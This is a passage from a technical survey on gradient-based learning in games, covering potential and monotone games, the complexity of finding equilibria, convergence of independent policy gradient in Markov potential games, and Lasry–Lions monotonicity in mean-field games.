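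The starting point determines which equilibrium the players reach. Before projection, each round multiplies the gap x − y by 1 + η, and for step sizes η below 2/3 the projection cannot close the gap or reverse its sign. Players who start with x > y therefore end at (1, −1), those who start with x < y end at (−1, 1), and only those who start with x = y reach the origin. With η = 0.1, players who start at (0.3, 0.2) reach (1, −1) after 32 rounds, while those who start at (0.2, 0.3) reach (−1, 1).

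### Why ascent usually avoids saddles

A similar argument explains Mazumdar and colleagues' result that gradient play almost surely avoids saddles. At a strict saddle, the second-derivative matrix of P has a positive eigenvalue λ. Near the saddle, each round multiplies the displacement from it along the corresponding eigenvector by about 1 + ηλ. So play can converge to the saddle only from a set of starting points that has fewer dimensions than the joint action space and therefore has zero volume.

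Starting points far from the saddle might still lead into that set. Without constraints, if the step size η is below 1/L, the starting points that do so have zero volume. Every eigenvalue of the derivative of one round's update is then at least 1 − ηL, which is positive, so the update has a smooth inverse. The points that reach the set after any number of rounds therefore have zero volume.

This guarantee does not limit how long players spend near a saddle. In (1, 2, 2) with η = 0.1, players who start at (0.5, 0.499999) are within 0.00002 of the origin after 32 rounds, but take 153 rounds to reach the corner (1, −1). After 50 rounds, they would still appear to have converged to the origin.

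The saddle must also be strict. Suppose both players, with actions between −1 and 1, receive the payoff

P = −(x + y)²/2 + (x − y)³/12.

The potential P is concave in each action, and the origin is a Nash equilibrium. The origin is only a saddle point of P, because both players gain if x rises and y falls by the same amount from there. But small gradient steps lead to the origin from every start with x < y, which is half the square, because P has no curvature at the origin in the direction that benefits both players.

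### Potential and monotone structure compared

In a potential game, J is minus the second-derivative matrix of P, so the game is monotone exactly when P is concave. If P is strictly concave, the game is strictly monotone and has at most one equilibrium. If P is not concave, gradient play on bounded sets still increases P and approaches critical points, but there may be several equilibria.

Neither property implies the other. Gradient descent converges in the game (1, 3, −3), which does not have even an ordinal potential. This is a counterexample to Letcher and colleagues' description of potential games as exactly the games in which gradient descent converges.

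Every two-player game in the quadratic family with a > 0 has one structure or the other. If b and c have the same sign, the game has a weighted potential. If they have opposite signs, or either is zero, it satisfies Rosen's condition for some weights. With three players, a game can have neither. Let the players stand in a ring, with payoffs

u_1 = −x²/2 − 3xy, u_2 = −y²/2 − 3yz, u_3 = −z²/2 − 3zx.

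Player 1's marginal payoff depends on y, but player 2's does not depend on x, so no weights make the Jacobian symmetric. Two of the Jacobian's eigenvalues have real part −0.5, so play spirals away from the origin and Rosen's condition also fails. If all actions must lie between −1 and 1, the origin is the only equilibrium, but players who take small steps never converge unless all three start with the same action.

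The table compares these games when every action lies between −1 and 1 and the players take small fixed steps.

| Game | Potential | Monotone | Equilibria | Outcome of gradient play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5, 0.5) | Strictly concave | Strongly | One | Converges to it |
| (1, 1, 1) | Concave, not strictly | Merely | A line segment | Converges to a point that depends on the start |
| (1, 2, 2) | Not concave | No | Three | Converges to a corner unless x = y |
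| (1, 3, −3) | None | Strongly | One | Converges to it |
| (0, 1, −1) | None | Merely | One | Circles unless it starts there |
| Ring of three | None | No | One | Never settles unless x = y = z |

The existence of a potential is also more fragile than strong monotonicity. An exact potential requires equalities between the players' cross-effects, which a tiny change to one payoff can break, although games close to a potential game approximately keep some of its behavior. Strong monotonicity is an inequality with a margin, so it still holds after any small enough change to F and its derivatives.

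### Neyman's theorem

A game with bounded action sets and a strictly concave potential P has only one correlated equilibrium. Neyman's theorem in *Correlated equilibrium and potential games* also covers smooth potentials that are concave but not strictly concave. In that case, if payoffs are bounded, every correlated equilibrium is a mixture of joint actions that maximize P.

When P has a maximizer x*, the proof uses the same deviation as the earlier argument for games that satisfy Rosen's condition, in which player i shifts its recommended action slightly towards x_i*. No such shift can raise the player's expected payoff in a correlated equilibrium, so the average of ∇P(x)·(x* − x) over the mediator's recommendations x is at most zero. Because P is concave, that product is at least P(x*) − P(x), which is never negative. So P(x) = P(x*) with probability one, and the mediator recommends only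 maximizers of P.

In the game (1, 1, 1), for example, a mediator can recommend only allowed points with x + y = 0, such as by choosing at random between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The conclusion fails in the game (1, 2, 2), where the potential is not concave, because always recommending the origin is a correlated equilibrium.

The theorem does not extend to coarse correlated equilibria. The game (1, 0.8, 0.8) has a strictly concave potential, but the coin toss between (1, −1) and (−1, 1) described earlier is also a coarse correlated equilibrium. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg, 2026) interprets such equilibria as the result of handing play to an intermediary, such as a platform or cartel, that cannot punish those who refuse. The paper characterizes the games in which such delegation can lead to only one outcome.

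### The potential is not welfare

Because the terms d_i can be anything, P need not measure how well the players do. Consider two players who choose contributions between 0 and 1, with payoffs

u_1 = 2y − x and u_2 = 2x − y.

The potential is −x − y and the total payoff is x + y, so any increase in the potential lowers the total payoff by the same amount. Gradient play converges to (0, 0), where each player's payoff is 0, although each would get 1 at (1, 1).

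In the duopoly, the two aims conflict less sharply. The potential is highest when each firm produces 1/3, which gives a total profit of 2/9. If the firms produced 1/2 combined, their total profit would be 1/4.

A potential does not show that the players have interests in common. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* demonstrates this with an oligopoly of three or more firms facing linear demand. When firms 1 and 2 both produce, each lowers the other's revenue by an amount proportional to the product of their outputs. Suppose firm 3 receives twice that amount. Its own output does not affect this payment, so its incentives stay the same, but the three effects sum to zero. Repeating this for every pair, and subtracting each firm's remaining profit from another firm's payoff, produces a zero-sum game with the same potential, equilibria and path of gradient play as the original oligopoly.

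### How hard an equilibrium is to find

The ascent proof also shows how quickly players get close to a critical point. Take η = 1/L and call |m|/η the remaining slope. Each round raises P by at least the squared slope divided by 2L, so the slope can exceed ε in at most

2LΔ/ε² rounds,

where Δ is the difference between the maximum of P and its starting value. In a concave game, a small remaining slope means that no player can gain much by deviating after that round. For (1, 2, 2) on the square, L = 3 and Δ is at most 4, so ε = 0.01 takes no more than 240,000 rounds. This is a real advantage over concave games in general, where even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard to find.

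Each further decimal place multiplies the bound by 100. For concave potentials, other algorithms reach high precision efficiently. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues, 2020) gives strong evidence that no algorithm can do so for general potentials. It proves that finding a critical point to high precision is CLS-complete, even for a function of two variables on a square.

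CLS stands for continuous local search. The related class PLS contains searches for a local optimum among finitely many candidates, where one can quickly check whether a candidate has a better neighbor. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, who introduced CLS in 2011, conjectured that it was smaller than the overlap of PPAD and PLS. Fearnley and colleagues prove that it equals the overlap. Therefore, given any PPAD problem and any PLS problem, a fast algorithm for a CLS-complete problem could quickly solve at least one of the two.

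A critical point of their two-variable function need not be an equilibrium, because the function may not be concave in either variable. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020) show in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games* that the problem remains CLS-complete for potentials that are explicit polynomials and concave in each variable separately. If each player controls one variable, the critical points of such a potential are the Nash equilibria. They also prove that finding a mixed equilibrium is CLS-complete in congestion games, where players choose among shared resources such as roads.

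*The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, 2026) shows that finding an equilibrium is hard even when the potential is quadratic and has no squared terms. In the paper's coordination games, each player chooses the probability of one of two moves and shares a common payoff with each neighbor in a network. The potential contains only constants, single variables and products of two different variables. An equilibrium in which nobody randomizes always exists, but finding one is PLS-complete, while finding any equilibrium, randomized or not, is CLS-complete.

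The proof starts from quadratic functions with squared terms, which were already known to be hard, and replaces each square z² by a product xy of two copies of z. This works only if the copies agree, so the proof adds control variables that make every equilibrium of the new game fall into one of two cases. If some control variable is strictly between 0 and 1, its copies agree and give a solution to the original problem. If all the control variables are 0 or 1, they encode a local optimum of a discrete search, which also yields a solution.

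Finding a local maximizer of the potential is harder still. Fearnley and colleagues cite earlier proofs that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They also cite proofs that even checking whether a point is a local maximizer is intractable. The saddle-avoidance result does not contradict this, because it does not cover degenerate saddles or limit the time players need to escape.

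## Markov potential games

In every game so far, an action earned a payoff and had no other consequence. In a Markov game, actions also affect the situation the players face next. Each round begins in one of finitely many states. The players see the state s and choose actions at the same time, and the joint action a determines each player's payoff r_i(s, a) and the probabilities of the next state. A policy π_i gives the probability with which player i chooses each action in each state. Its value is the expected discounted total

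V_i(s, π) = E[r_i(s_0, a_0) + γr_i(s_1, a_1) + γ²r_i(s_2, a_2) + …], with s_0 = s,

where the discount factor γ is below 1. At a Nash policy, no player can raise its value from any starting state by changing its own policy alone.

If we treat a whole policy as one long action and its value as the payoff, gradient play becomes independent policy gradient.

Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, call a Markov game a Markov potential game if some function Φ satisfies

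V_i(s, π_i′, π_−i) − V_i(s, π_i, π_−i) = Φ(s, π_i′, π_−i) − Φ(s, π_i, π_−i)

for every player, every state and every change of one player's policy. Such a game always has a Nash policy in which nobody randomizes. To find one, start where Φ is highest and replace each player's policy in turn with a best reply that doesn't randomize. Φ can't rise any further, so it stays at its maximum throughout.

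### Potentials in single states

It is tempting to check for a potential one state at a time, but Leonardos and colleagues show that this fails in both directions.

A Markov game can lack a potential even when the game in each state has one. In one example, player 1 earns 2 per round in state A and player 2 earns 2 per round in state B, whatever they do. Payoffs within each state are constant, so each single-state game trivially has a potential. Each player has two actions, and the state changes exactly when their actions differ. In state A, player 1 therefore wants to match player 2's action, while player 2 wants to avoid a match. For any pair of deterministic policies, one of the players would gain by switching, so the Markov game has no potential.

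Conversely, a Markov game can have a potential even if one of its states is zero-sum. Suppose two players play a zero-sum game in one state, and in the next round each receives the other's earlier payoff divided by the discount factor γ. Discounting cancels the division, so over the two rounds each player gets the sum of the two original payoffs, which is zero. They then play a potential game and return to the first state with a probability they cannot influence. The players have no real conflict in the zero-sum state because the next round cancels their gains and losses.

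### Values are not concave in policies

Suppose a single player earns 1 in each round until it leaves, and after each round it stays with probability p. With discount factor γ, its expected discounted reward is 1/(1 − γp). For γ = 0.9, this is 1 at p = 0, about 1.8 at p = 0.5 and 10 at p = 1. A concave function with the same endpoints would be at least 5.5 at p = 0.5. The reward curves upward because a higher p makes the player more likely both to reach a given round and to stay after it.

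Markov games are therefore not concave games in general, and a critical point of Φ need not be an equilibrium for the reasons given earlier. A property called gradient dominance takes the place of concavity. It follows from an exact formula for the gain when player i switches from π_i to π_i′:

gain = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ_s d′(s) Σ_a (π_i′(a|s) − π_i(a|s)) Q_i(s, a).

Here d′(s) is the share of discounted time that play spends in state s after the switch. Q_i(s, a) is player i's value from choosing action a in state s and then following its current policy. The slope of player i's value in the direction of π_i′ has the same formula, with the current shares d(s) in place of d′(s).

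1. Suppose no small change of policy helps player i, and play currently visits every state. Then no state has an action with a higher Q_i than the current policy achieves there, because shifting towards that action would help.
2. Every state's term in the gain formula is then zero or negative, for any π_i′ and any shares d′(s).
3. So no policy is better, and π_i is a best response among all policies.

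The argument also limits how far the slope can understate a possible gain. If play starts in state s with probability μ(s), then d(s) is at least (1 − γ)μ(s). The largest gain from switching is therefore at most D/(1 − γ) times the largest gain the slope predicts, where D is the largest ratio of d(s) to μ(s) over all states and policies. In the one-player example at p = 0, the slope predicts a gain of 0.9 from moving to p = 1, but the true gain is 9, which is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ).

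The result requires play to visit every state. Suppose a player earns 1 per round by staying in its room, while in another room it could earn 10 per round with the right action or lose 10 with the wrong one. If its policy is to stay, and to take the wrong action if it ever leaves, then leaving would lower its reward. The gradient for the second room's action is zero because the player never goes there, so policy gradient is stuck at a poor policy.

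### Why independent policy gradient works

The convergence proof combines gradient dominance with the ascent argument for static potentials. Let n be the number of players, S the number of states, A the largest number of actions and Δ the range of Φ.

1. Φ and V_i have the same gradient in π_i, and the projections act on each player separately. The players' joint motion is therefore projected gradient ascent on Φ.
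2. Leonardos and colleagues show that the gradient of Φ has Lipschitz constant L = 2nγA/(1 − γ)³.
3. With η = 1/L, the remaining slope (the length of the joint move divided by η) can exceed g in at most 2LΔ/g² rounds.
4. After a round in which it is at most g, Φ rises at a rate of at most 2g in any allowed direction. Two policies of one player are at most √(2S) apart, so the slope predicts a gain of at most 2g√(2S) for any player.
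5. By gradient dominance, the true gain is at most D/(1 − γ) times this.

Choosing g to make the last bound equal to ε gives an ε-Nash policy, from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating, within

32nγASD²Δ/((1 − γ)⁵ε²) rounds.

Leonardos and colleagues get 16 instead of 32 because they take the distance in step 4 to be at most √S. The bound guarantees that some round comes this close to equilibrium, but not that the last round does.

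The guarantee is weak when players care about the distant future, because the bound depends on a power of 1 − γ. For 8 players with 4 actions each, 2 states and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 2 × 10¹⁵ rounds when Δ = 100 and ε = 1, even if D is 1. An ε of 1 is 1 percent of the most a player can earn if payoffs are at most 1 per round. When players estimate their gradients from samples, the bound grows as 1/ε⁶ instead of 1/ε².

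### Faster rates and their constants

Policy gradient learns slowly in rarely visited states because each state's gradient is proportional to d(s). Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022) remove this factor in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, so each player adds ηQ_i(s, a) to its probabilities and projects the result onto the probability simplex. Their bound is still of order 1/ε², but it no longer depends explicitly on the number of states.

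The number of states can still matter indirectly, because the bound depends on how much the states that policies visit can differ from those where play starts, and this mismatch can grow with the number of states. For very large state spaces, Ding and colleagues also give a version for values that are linear in known features of the state, which needs on the order of 1/ε⁵ samples. An optimistic version of their method converges both in two-player zero-sum Markov games and in games where all players have the same payoff, and the players need not know which kind they are playing.

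Natural policy gradient rescales the gradient to allow large changes even when a probability is close to zero. In each state, a player multiplies the probability of each action by

exp(η·advantage/(1 − γ))

and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The advantage is Q_i(s, a) minus the value of the current policy in s. This is the exponential weights rule, applied separately in each state.

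Fox, McAleer and colleagues (2021), in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games*, prove last-iterate convergence to a Nash policy with a small fixed step size, but give no rate. For 8 players with 4 actions and γ = 0.99, the proof requires a step size below 4 × 10⁻¹¹. Some limit on the step size is necessary, since exponential weights can behave chaotically in potential games when the steps are large.

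Later work proved a rate of order 1/ε². *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) improved this to 1/ε under a further assumption. A player with two actions shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the better action's payoff is higher by δ, and the player chooses that action with probability x. The player could gain (1 − x)δ by always choosing it. A small step of size η raises the player's payoff by about ηx(1 − x)δ², which is ηxδ times this possible gain.

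- If x and δ stay above fixed positive levels, each round raises the potential in proportion to the possible gain. The potential is bounded, so the possible gains have a bounded sum, and their average over T rounds is of order 1/T.
- If δ has no lower bound, we know only that it is at least as large as the possible gain. The squares of the possible gains then have a bounded sum, so the average is of order 1/√T.

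Sun and colleagues call δ the suboptimality gap. In a Markov game, δ is the smallest difference, across all players and states, between the advantages of the best and second-best actions. They assume that δ approaches a positive limit δ*. This fails, for example, when play approaches an equilibrium at which a player's two best actions in some state become equally good. The faster rate also begins only after a finite but unspecified number of rounds.

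Sun and colleagues converted the bounds in the table to common notation, without numerical factors. M is 1 divided by the smallest share of time that any policy spends in any state, so it is at least the number of states. The constant c is the smallest probability that any player ever gives to its currently best actions in any state.

| Method | Rounds for an average error of ε |
|---|---|
| Projected policy gradient | nAM²/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) |
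| Ding and colleagues' method | nAM⁴/((1 − γ)²ε²), or n²A²M²/((1 − γ)⁷ε⁴) |
| Natural policy gradient, earlier analysis | nM/((1 − γ)³cε²) |
| Natural policy gradient, Sun and colleagues | √n·M/((1 − γ)²cδ*ε) |

The last bound is much better in n, γ and ε, but c and δ* depend on the path of play and are unknown in advance. When c is small, the players put very little probability on their best actions, and recovery can be very slow.

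Sun and colleagues tested the assumption in a game with three players and random common payoffs, where the gap settled at a positive value. They also ran a congestion game with 8 players, 4 facilities and γ = 0.99. Players prefer crowded facilities, but if more than half choose the same one, the game moves to a state with lower payoffs and stays there until they spread out evenly. Natural policy gradient approached the Nash policies fastest of the methods compared.

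### Which Markov games have a potential

Only a few general conditions are known to guarantee a potential:

- Every single-state game has a potential, and the players' actions do not affect the next state.
- All players have the same payoff in every state.
- Each player's payoff is a common term plus a term whose expected discounted total the player cannot influence, even by changing which states occur. This covers both conditions above.
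- Each player controls only its own local state, and the payoffs have a potential in the players' local states and actions.

The fourth condition comes from Jordan and Kamgarpour's *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026). A simple test shows that the condition needs a restriction on policies.

Suppose player 1 decides whether play reaches some later state, and player 2 chooses between two actions there. Player 1 steers play into the state, player 2 switches actions, player 1 steers play away again, and player 2 switches back. Both policies are then back where they started, so the changes in Φ must add up to zero. Player 2's second switch doesn't change Φ, because play no longer reaches the state. The other three changes cancel only if player 2's choice in that state alters both players' values by the same amount.

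Few games with conflicting interests pass this test once actions affect the state. Jordan and Kamgarpour state their condition for policies that may respond to every player's local state. With such policies, player 2 could reward player 1 for being in a certain local state without lowering its own payoff, and the game would fail the test. The condition holds if each player responds only to its own local state.

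A routing example in Fox and colleagues' paper has the same problem. Players move through a network and are penalized for congestion on each link. The paper's explicit potential is correct if players ignore one another's positions, but it can fail if policies depend on everyone's position. Player 1's route may then determine whether player 2 has to choose between two empty links, a choice that matters only to player 2. Sun and colleagues' congestion game also meets none of the four conditions, because crowding changes the state and the other players may respond to that change. Its results are therefore weak evidence for the theorem, though they suggest that the method can work where the theorem does not apply.

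### Markov α-potential games

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Markov α-Potential Games*, say that the field lacks real-world examples that provably have an exact potential. They therefore allow an error, much as earlier work did for static games. The error of a candidate potential Φ is the largest difference, over all unilateral changes of policy, between the change in the deviating player's value and the change in Φ. The game's α is the smallest error that any suitable Φ can achieve.

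Every finite Markov game satisfies the definition for some finite α, since even Φ = 0 gives a bounded error. The resulting guarantees weaken as α grows. If a joint policy maximizes Φ from every starting state, no player can gain more than α by deviating, because deviating cannot raise Φ, and the player's value can rise by at most α more than Φ does.

Gradient methods have a much weaker guarantee. Guo and colleagues analyze Ding and colleagues' method by its Nash regret, the average over rounds of the most that any player could gain by deviating. Up to a numerical factor, it is at most

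(k²√(nA)/(1 − γ)³)·√(Δ/T + n²α),

where k is the smaller of S and the mismatch coefficient D. The n²α appears because Φ can fall by that much in a round even when every player moves in a direction that improves its own value. This term does not shrink with T. With two players, two actions, k = 2 and γ = 0.9, the bound levels off at 16,000√α. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, no player can gain more than 10, so the bound is informative only when α is below about 4 × 10⁻⁷.

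Guo and colleagues bound α in two classes of games. In one, the perturbed team game, each player's payoff is a common payoff plus a private term of size at most κ, and they prove that α ≤ 2κ/(1 − γ)². A simpler argument gives α ≤ 2κ/(1 − γ). Let Φ be the value of the common payoff. Each player's value differs from Φ by the discounted total of their private term, which is at most κ/(1 − γ) in size, so a change of policy changes this difference by at most 2κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 20 instead of 2,000. In Guo and colleagues' numerical estimates, α also grows much more slowly with γ than their bound does.

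In a Markov congestion game, players choose among shared resources, and the next state depends on how heavily they use each one. If the transition probabilities change at a rate of at most ζ as usage changes, then

α ≤ 2ζγS|E|Ψ/(n(1 − γ)),

where |E| is the number of resources and Ψ is the maximum of the proposed potential. The bound falls as 1/n because each player contributes only 1/n of total usage and so hardly affects the state. But each player's payoff in this model also carries a factor of 1/n. Relative to what a player can earn, the bound does not improve as the number of players grows. It is small only if usage has little effect on the next state.

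### Samples and partial observation

All these bounds assume that players know their Q_i exactly. Etesami (2026), in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, studies players who see the state but learn only from their own realized payoffs. If they hold their policies fixed while collecting samples, their Nash regret is of order T^(−1/4), plus terms that do not shrink. If they update after every round, and only in the state they just visited, the rate is T^(−2/15). Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 at this rate takes 10¹⁵ rounds instead of 10⁸.

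These bounds hold with high probability and do not depend on the mismatch coefficient. However, the remaining terms grow with α, any bias in the players' estimates, and how much one player's action can shift the transition probabilities. The guarantee is therefore most useful when each player has little influence on the state.

Jordan and Kamgarpour consider players who do not even see their own local states, only noisy observations of them. The best policy may then depend on everything a player has seen. They let each player use only its last m observations, and the actions between them, in a game of H rounds. The paper assumes that the effect of older information on a player's beliefs shrinks by a factor of 1 − ρ per round. If the fully observed game has a potential, the game played on these short histories has one up to an error of at most

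8H²(1 − ρ)^(m−1).

The number of samples the method needs grows exponentially with m but not with the number of players. With H = 100 and ρ = 0.5, m must be 21 to bring this error below 0.1. If each player also has two actions, and every observation has probability at least 1/4 in every local state, the proof requires more than 10⁷⁹ episodes per update for a target error of 0.1. In simulations of two small games, the method converged, and longer histories gave a closer approximation to equilibrium.

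When each player controls its own local state, convergence does not always require a potential. Etesami (2026), in *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains*, describes a policy by the long-run share of time a player spends on each combination of local state and action. A player's average payoff is linear in its own shares, so the game becomes concave in these variables. Players who see only their own local states and payoffs then have average regret of order T^(−1/2), which leads to approximate coarse correlated equilibria for any payoffs. For actual play to converge to an approximate Nash policy, the game must also satisfy variational stability. As in finite games, the strict form of that condition can hold only at an equilibrium where each player has a single best reply.

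## Lasry–Lions monotonicity in games with very many players

A game with a million commuters is too large to analyse player by player. A mean-field game replaces them with a continuum of players, each too small to affect the whole, who respond only to how the others are distributed. Lasry and Lions, and separately Huang, Malhamé and Caines, introduced the model in the mid-2000s. Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, describe it as a tractable way to analyse approximate Nash equilibria of games that are otherwise hard to solve.

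In the simplest version, each person chooses one of finitely many places. Let m(a) be the share of people at place a, and r(a, m) the payoff there. A distribution m is an equilibrium if every occupied place is a best reply to m. An equilibrium is therefore a fixed point, since optimal responses to m can reproduce m. Finding one can be hard. *Last Iterate Convergence in Monotone Mean Field Games* (Isobe, Abe and Ariu, 2024) cites a proof that the problem is PPAD-complete under fairly general assumptions.

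### Crowd aversion and uniqueness

The Lasry–Lions condition is

Σ_a (r(a, m) − r(a, m′))(m(a) − m′(a)) ≤ 0 for all distributions m and m′.

With F(m) = −r(·, m), the Lasry–Lions condition is the usual monotonicity inequality (F(m) − F(m′))·(m − m′) ≥ 0. A player who chooses places with probabilities p earns p·r(m). As in a finite game, r(m) is the gradient of that player's payoff with respect to p, but here the player's own choice doesn't change m. *Learning in anonymous nonatomic games with applications to first-order mean field games* (Hadikhanloo, 2017) interprets the condition as crowd aversion, meaning that on average people dislike the actions that many others choose.

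If the inequality is strict whenever m ≠ m′, there is at most one equilibrium distribution. The proof is Rosen's uniqueness argument with shares of people in place of actions. If m and m′ are both equilibria, adding their equilibrium conditions gives (r(m) − r(m′))·(m − m′) ≥ 0, which contradicts the strict inequality unless m = m′.

Suppose players choose between two places, A and B, and the payoff at each place is minus the share of people there. If a share x is at A, choosing A over B gains a player (1 − x) − x = 1 − 2x. A is better when x is below one half and worse when x is above it, so the only equilibrium is x = 1/2. For two shares x and x′ at A, the sum in the Lasry–Lions condition is −2(x − x′)², so the strict form holds. If everyone adjusts their probability of choosing A by gradient play with step size η, each round multiplies the gap between x and 1/2 by 1 − 2η.

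Now suppose the reward for an action rises with the share of players choosing it, so that r(a, m) = m(a). The equilibria are x = 0, x = 1/2 and x = 1. The sum becomes 2(x − x′)², which is positive whenever x ≠ x′, so the monotonicity condition fails. Each round of gradient play multiplies the distance from x = 1/2 by 1 + 2η until everyone chooses the same action. If 51 percent of players start at A and η = 0.1, all of them are at A after 22 rounds. Play still converges because the game has a potential.

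Hadikhanloo also proves that the equilibrium is unique under monotonicity that need not be strict, provided almost every player has exactly one best reply to each distribution. The two-place game does not meet this condition, because both places are equally good at x = 1/2, so the uniqueness of its equilibrium depends on the strict inequality.

### Games that unfold over time

In most mean-field games people move between states for H rounds. Let μ_t(s) be the share in state s at time t, and ρ_t(s, a) the share who are in state s and choose action a. The payoff r(s, a, μ_t) depends on where everyone is. The Lasry–Lions condition becomes

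Σ_t Σ_{s,a} (r(s, a, μ_t) − r(s, a, μ′_t))(ρ_t(s, a) − ρ′_t(s, a)) ≤ 0.

A player's total payoff in a Markov game is linear in its own occupation measure ρ, although it is not concave in its policy. Guo and Laurière use this linearity to write one player's problem as a linear program. If the crowd does not affect how players move, the possible occupation measures form a fixed convex polytope. Aydın, Başar and Saldi (2026), in *Monotone Inclusion Approach to Weakly Monotone Discrete-Time Finite-Horizon Mean-Field Games*, show that the equilibria are then exactly the solutions of a variational inequality on that polytope. When congestion slows players down, the polytope changes with the crowd and this equivalence no longer holds.

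Lasry–Lions monotonicity is easy to check when the payoff is a private term plus a crowd term that depends only on the player's state and the distribution of players across states. The private terms cancel, so only the crowd term needs to be checked. For example, the crowd term −log μ(s) satisfies the condition because it falls as the share of players in state s rises.

Strict crowd aversion of this kind determines how players are distributed across states, but doesn't always determine their actions. If two actions in the last round have the same payoff, players can choose either. Perolat, Perrin and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up Mean Field Games with Online Mirror Descent*, state a uniqueness result for policies in this class of games, but uniqueness holds only for the distributions.

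### Fictitious play and mirror descent

In fictitious play, everybody best-responds each round to the average of all past distributions. Let m̄ be that average and b the distribution of best replies to it. The exploitability φ = r(m̄)·(b − m̄) is the most that a player could gain by deviating from m̄. In continuous time m̄ moves towards b at rate 1/t, which changes φ in the following ways:

- Moving m̄ towards b closes the gap between them, which lowers φ at rate φ/t.
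- The move also changes the payoffs. By the Lasry–Lions condition, places that gain people lose appeal relative to those that lose people, so this change cannot raise φ.
- The best reply b may change too, but to first order this has no effect on φ, because b was already optimal.

So dφ/dt ≤ −φ/t, and exploitability falls at least as fast as 1/t. Perolat and colleagues prove this for games over time, including games with several populations.

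The guarantee applies to the average over rounds. In the two-place game, the best reply to an average of 51 percent at A is for everybody to go to B. Except when there is an exact tie, the whole crowd is in one place every round and incurs a cost of 1 instead of 1/2, while the average after n rounds comes within 1/(2n) of one half. Hadikhanloo proves that actual play also converges, but only when best replies are unique, because they change smoothly with the average only in that case.

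In online mirror descent, players keep a running total of the Q-values for each state and action, computed against the current crowd. In every state, they apply the exponential weights rule to these totals instead of playing a best reply.

Let J(π, μ) be the payoff of one player who uses policy π in a crowd distributed as μ. Take an equilibrium (π*, μ*) and let H measure how far the current policy π is from π*, weighting each state by μ*. Perolat and colleagues show that in continuous time

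dH/dt = [J(π, μ*) − J(π*, μ*)] + [J(π, μ) − J(π*, μ) − J(π, μ*) + J(π*, μ*)].

The first bracket is at most zero because π* is a best reply to μ*, and the second is at most zero because it is the Lasry–Lions sum for the two policies. If the second bracket is negative whenever the two distributions differ, the policy converges to the set of equilibria, though the proof gives no convergence rate.

Algorithms take finite steps, and steps that are too large can prevent convergence. In the two-place game, mirror descent converges for every step size below 4. With a step size of 5, the crowd ends up alternating between 86 percent and 14 percent at A. Hadikhanloo proves convergence in discrete time with steps of 1/n for games in which each player's cost is convex in its own action.

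### Experiments with billions of states

Perolat and colleagues compared mirror descent with fictitious play in the environments below. They count each combination of position, time step, population and history of shared random events as a separate state.

| Environment | What the players do | States |
|---|---|---|
| Random games | Move through randomly generated states and avoid crowds | 2,000 to 20,000 |
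| Building | Leave 20 floors of 200 by 200 cells by the stairs | 8 billion |
| Moving attraction | Follow a point that jumps at random on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid | 273 billion |
| Chase | Several populations hunt one another in a cycle | 50 million and 800 million |

Every payoff included a crowd-aversion term of the form −log μ. In the chase, whatever one population gains from meeting another, the other loses. These gains and losses cancel in the Lasry–Lions sum, like the cross-effects in the game (1, 3, −3), and the crowd aversion within each population makes the game monotone.

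Exploitability fell faster under mirror descent than under fictitious play with either shrinking or constant steps in the random games, the building game and a chase with four populations. In the random games, mirror descent worked consistently with a step size of 0.1 but was sometimes unstable with a step size of 1. Mirror descent also needs half as much memory as fictitious play, 5 terabytes instead of 10 for the moving attraction game, though the paper compares exploitability only on a smaller version of that game.

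These runs show that the method can compute equilibria of very large models. They are weaker evidence about how real crowds learn, because the program was given the rules of movement and the payoffs, and it calculated the whole distribution and the exact Q-values in every round.

### Last-iterate convergence without strictness

When the Lasry–Lions sum can be zero for two different distributions, mirror descent may circle, as gradient play does in the game (0, 1, −1). Isobe and colleagues use a proximal-point method, the re-centring idea from the section on merely monotone games. In each outer round, they solve a game with a penalty of weight λ for moving away from the previous policy.

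Isobe and colleagues state that the policies converge to the set of equilibria if payoffs are Lipschitz in the distribution, every state is reachable at every time, and the initial policy gives every action positive probability. They don't give a convergence rate. Their main lemma shows that each outer round reduces the policy's distance to π* by at least the difference between the payoffs of π* and the new policy against the equilibrium crowd.

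The argument they outline then treats this loss as a measure of distance from equilibrium. This fails in the two-place game because every policy earns the same when the crowd is evenly split, so the loss is zero even for "everyone go to A". The step proves only that policies approach the best replies to the equilibrium crowd. The method does converge in the two-place game, so the theorem may well be true, but proving it would take a different argument.

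Solving each penalised game exactly is impractical, so Isobe and colleagues solve it approximately with a regularized form of mirror descent. They prove that each inner step of size η multiplies the divergence from the penalised equilibrium by at most 1 − λη/2 if η is small enough. Their evidence for the combination of inner and outer rounds is experimental.

Aydın and colleagues obtain an explicit rate by applying Cai and Zheng's anchored gradient step to occupation measures. After each step, a quadratic program projects the result back onto the polytope. With S states, A actions and payoffs with Lipschitz constant L_r in the distribution, the tangent residual after T rounds is at most

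25γ√(2H)·S·A·L_r/√(T − 1 + γ), with γ ≥ 2.

The bound holds without regularization and even when the game has many equilibria, and play converges to the equilibrium nearest its starting point. As before, the algorithm needs the transition probabilities as input, and these must not depend on how the population is distributed.

They also give a game in which the method converges no faster than 1/√T. It is the two-place game with an extra first round, in which everybody starts in a third state and chooses where to go. For this game, the upper bound guarantees a residual of 0.01 only after about 900 million rounds.

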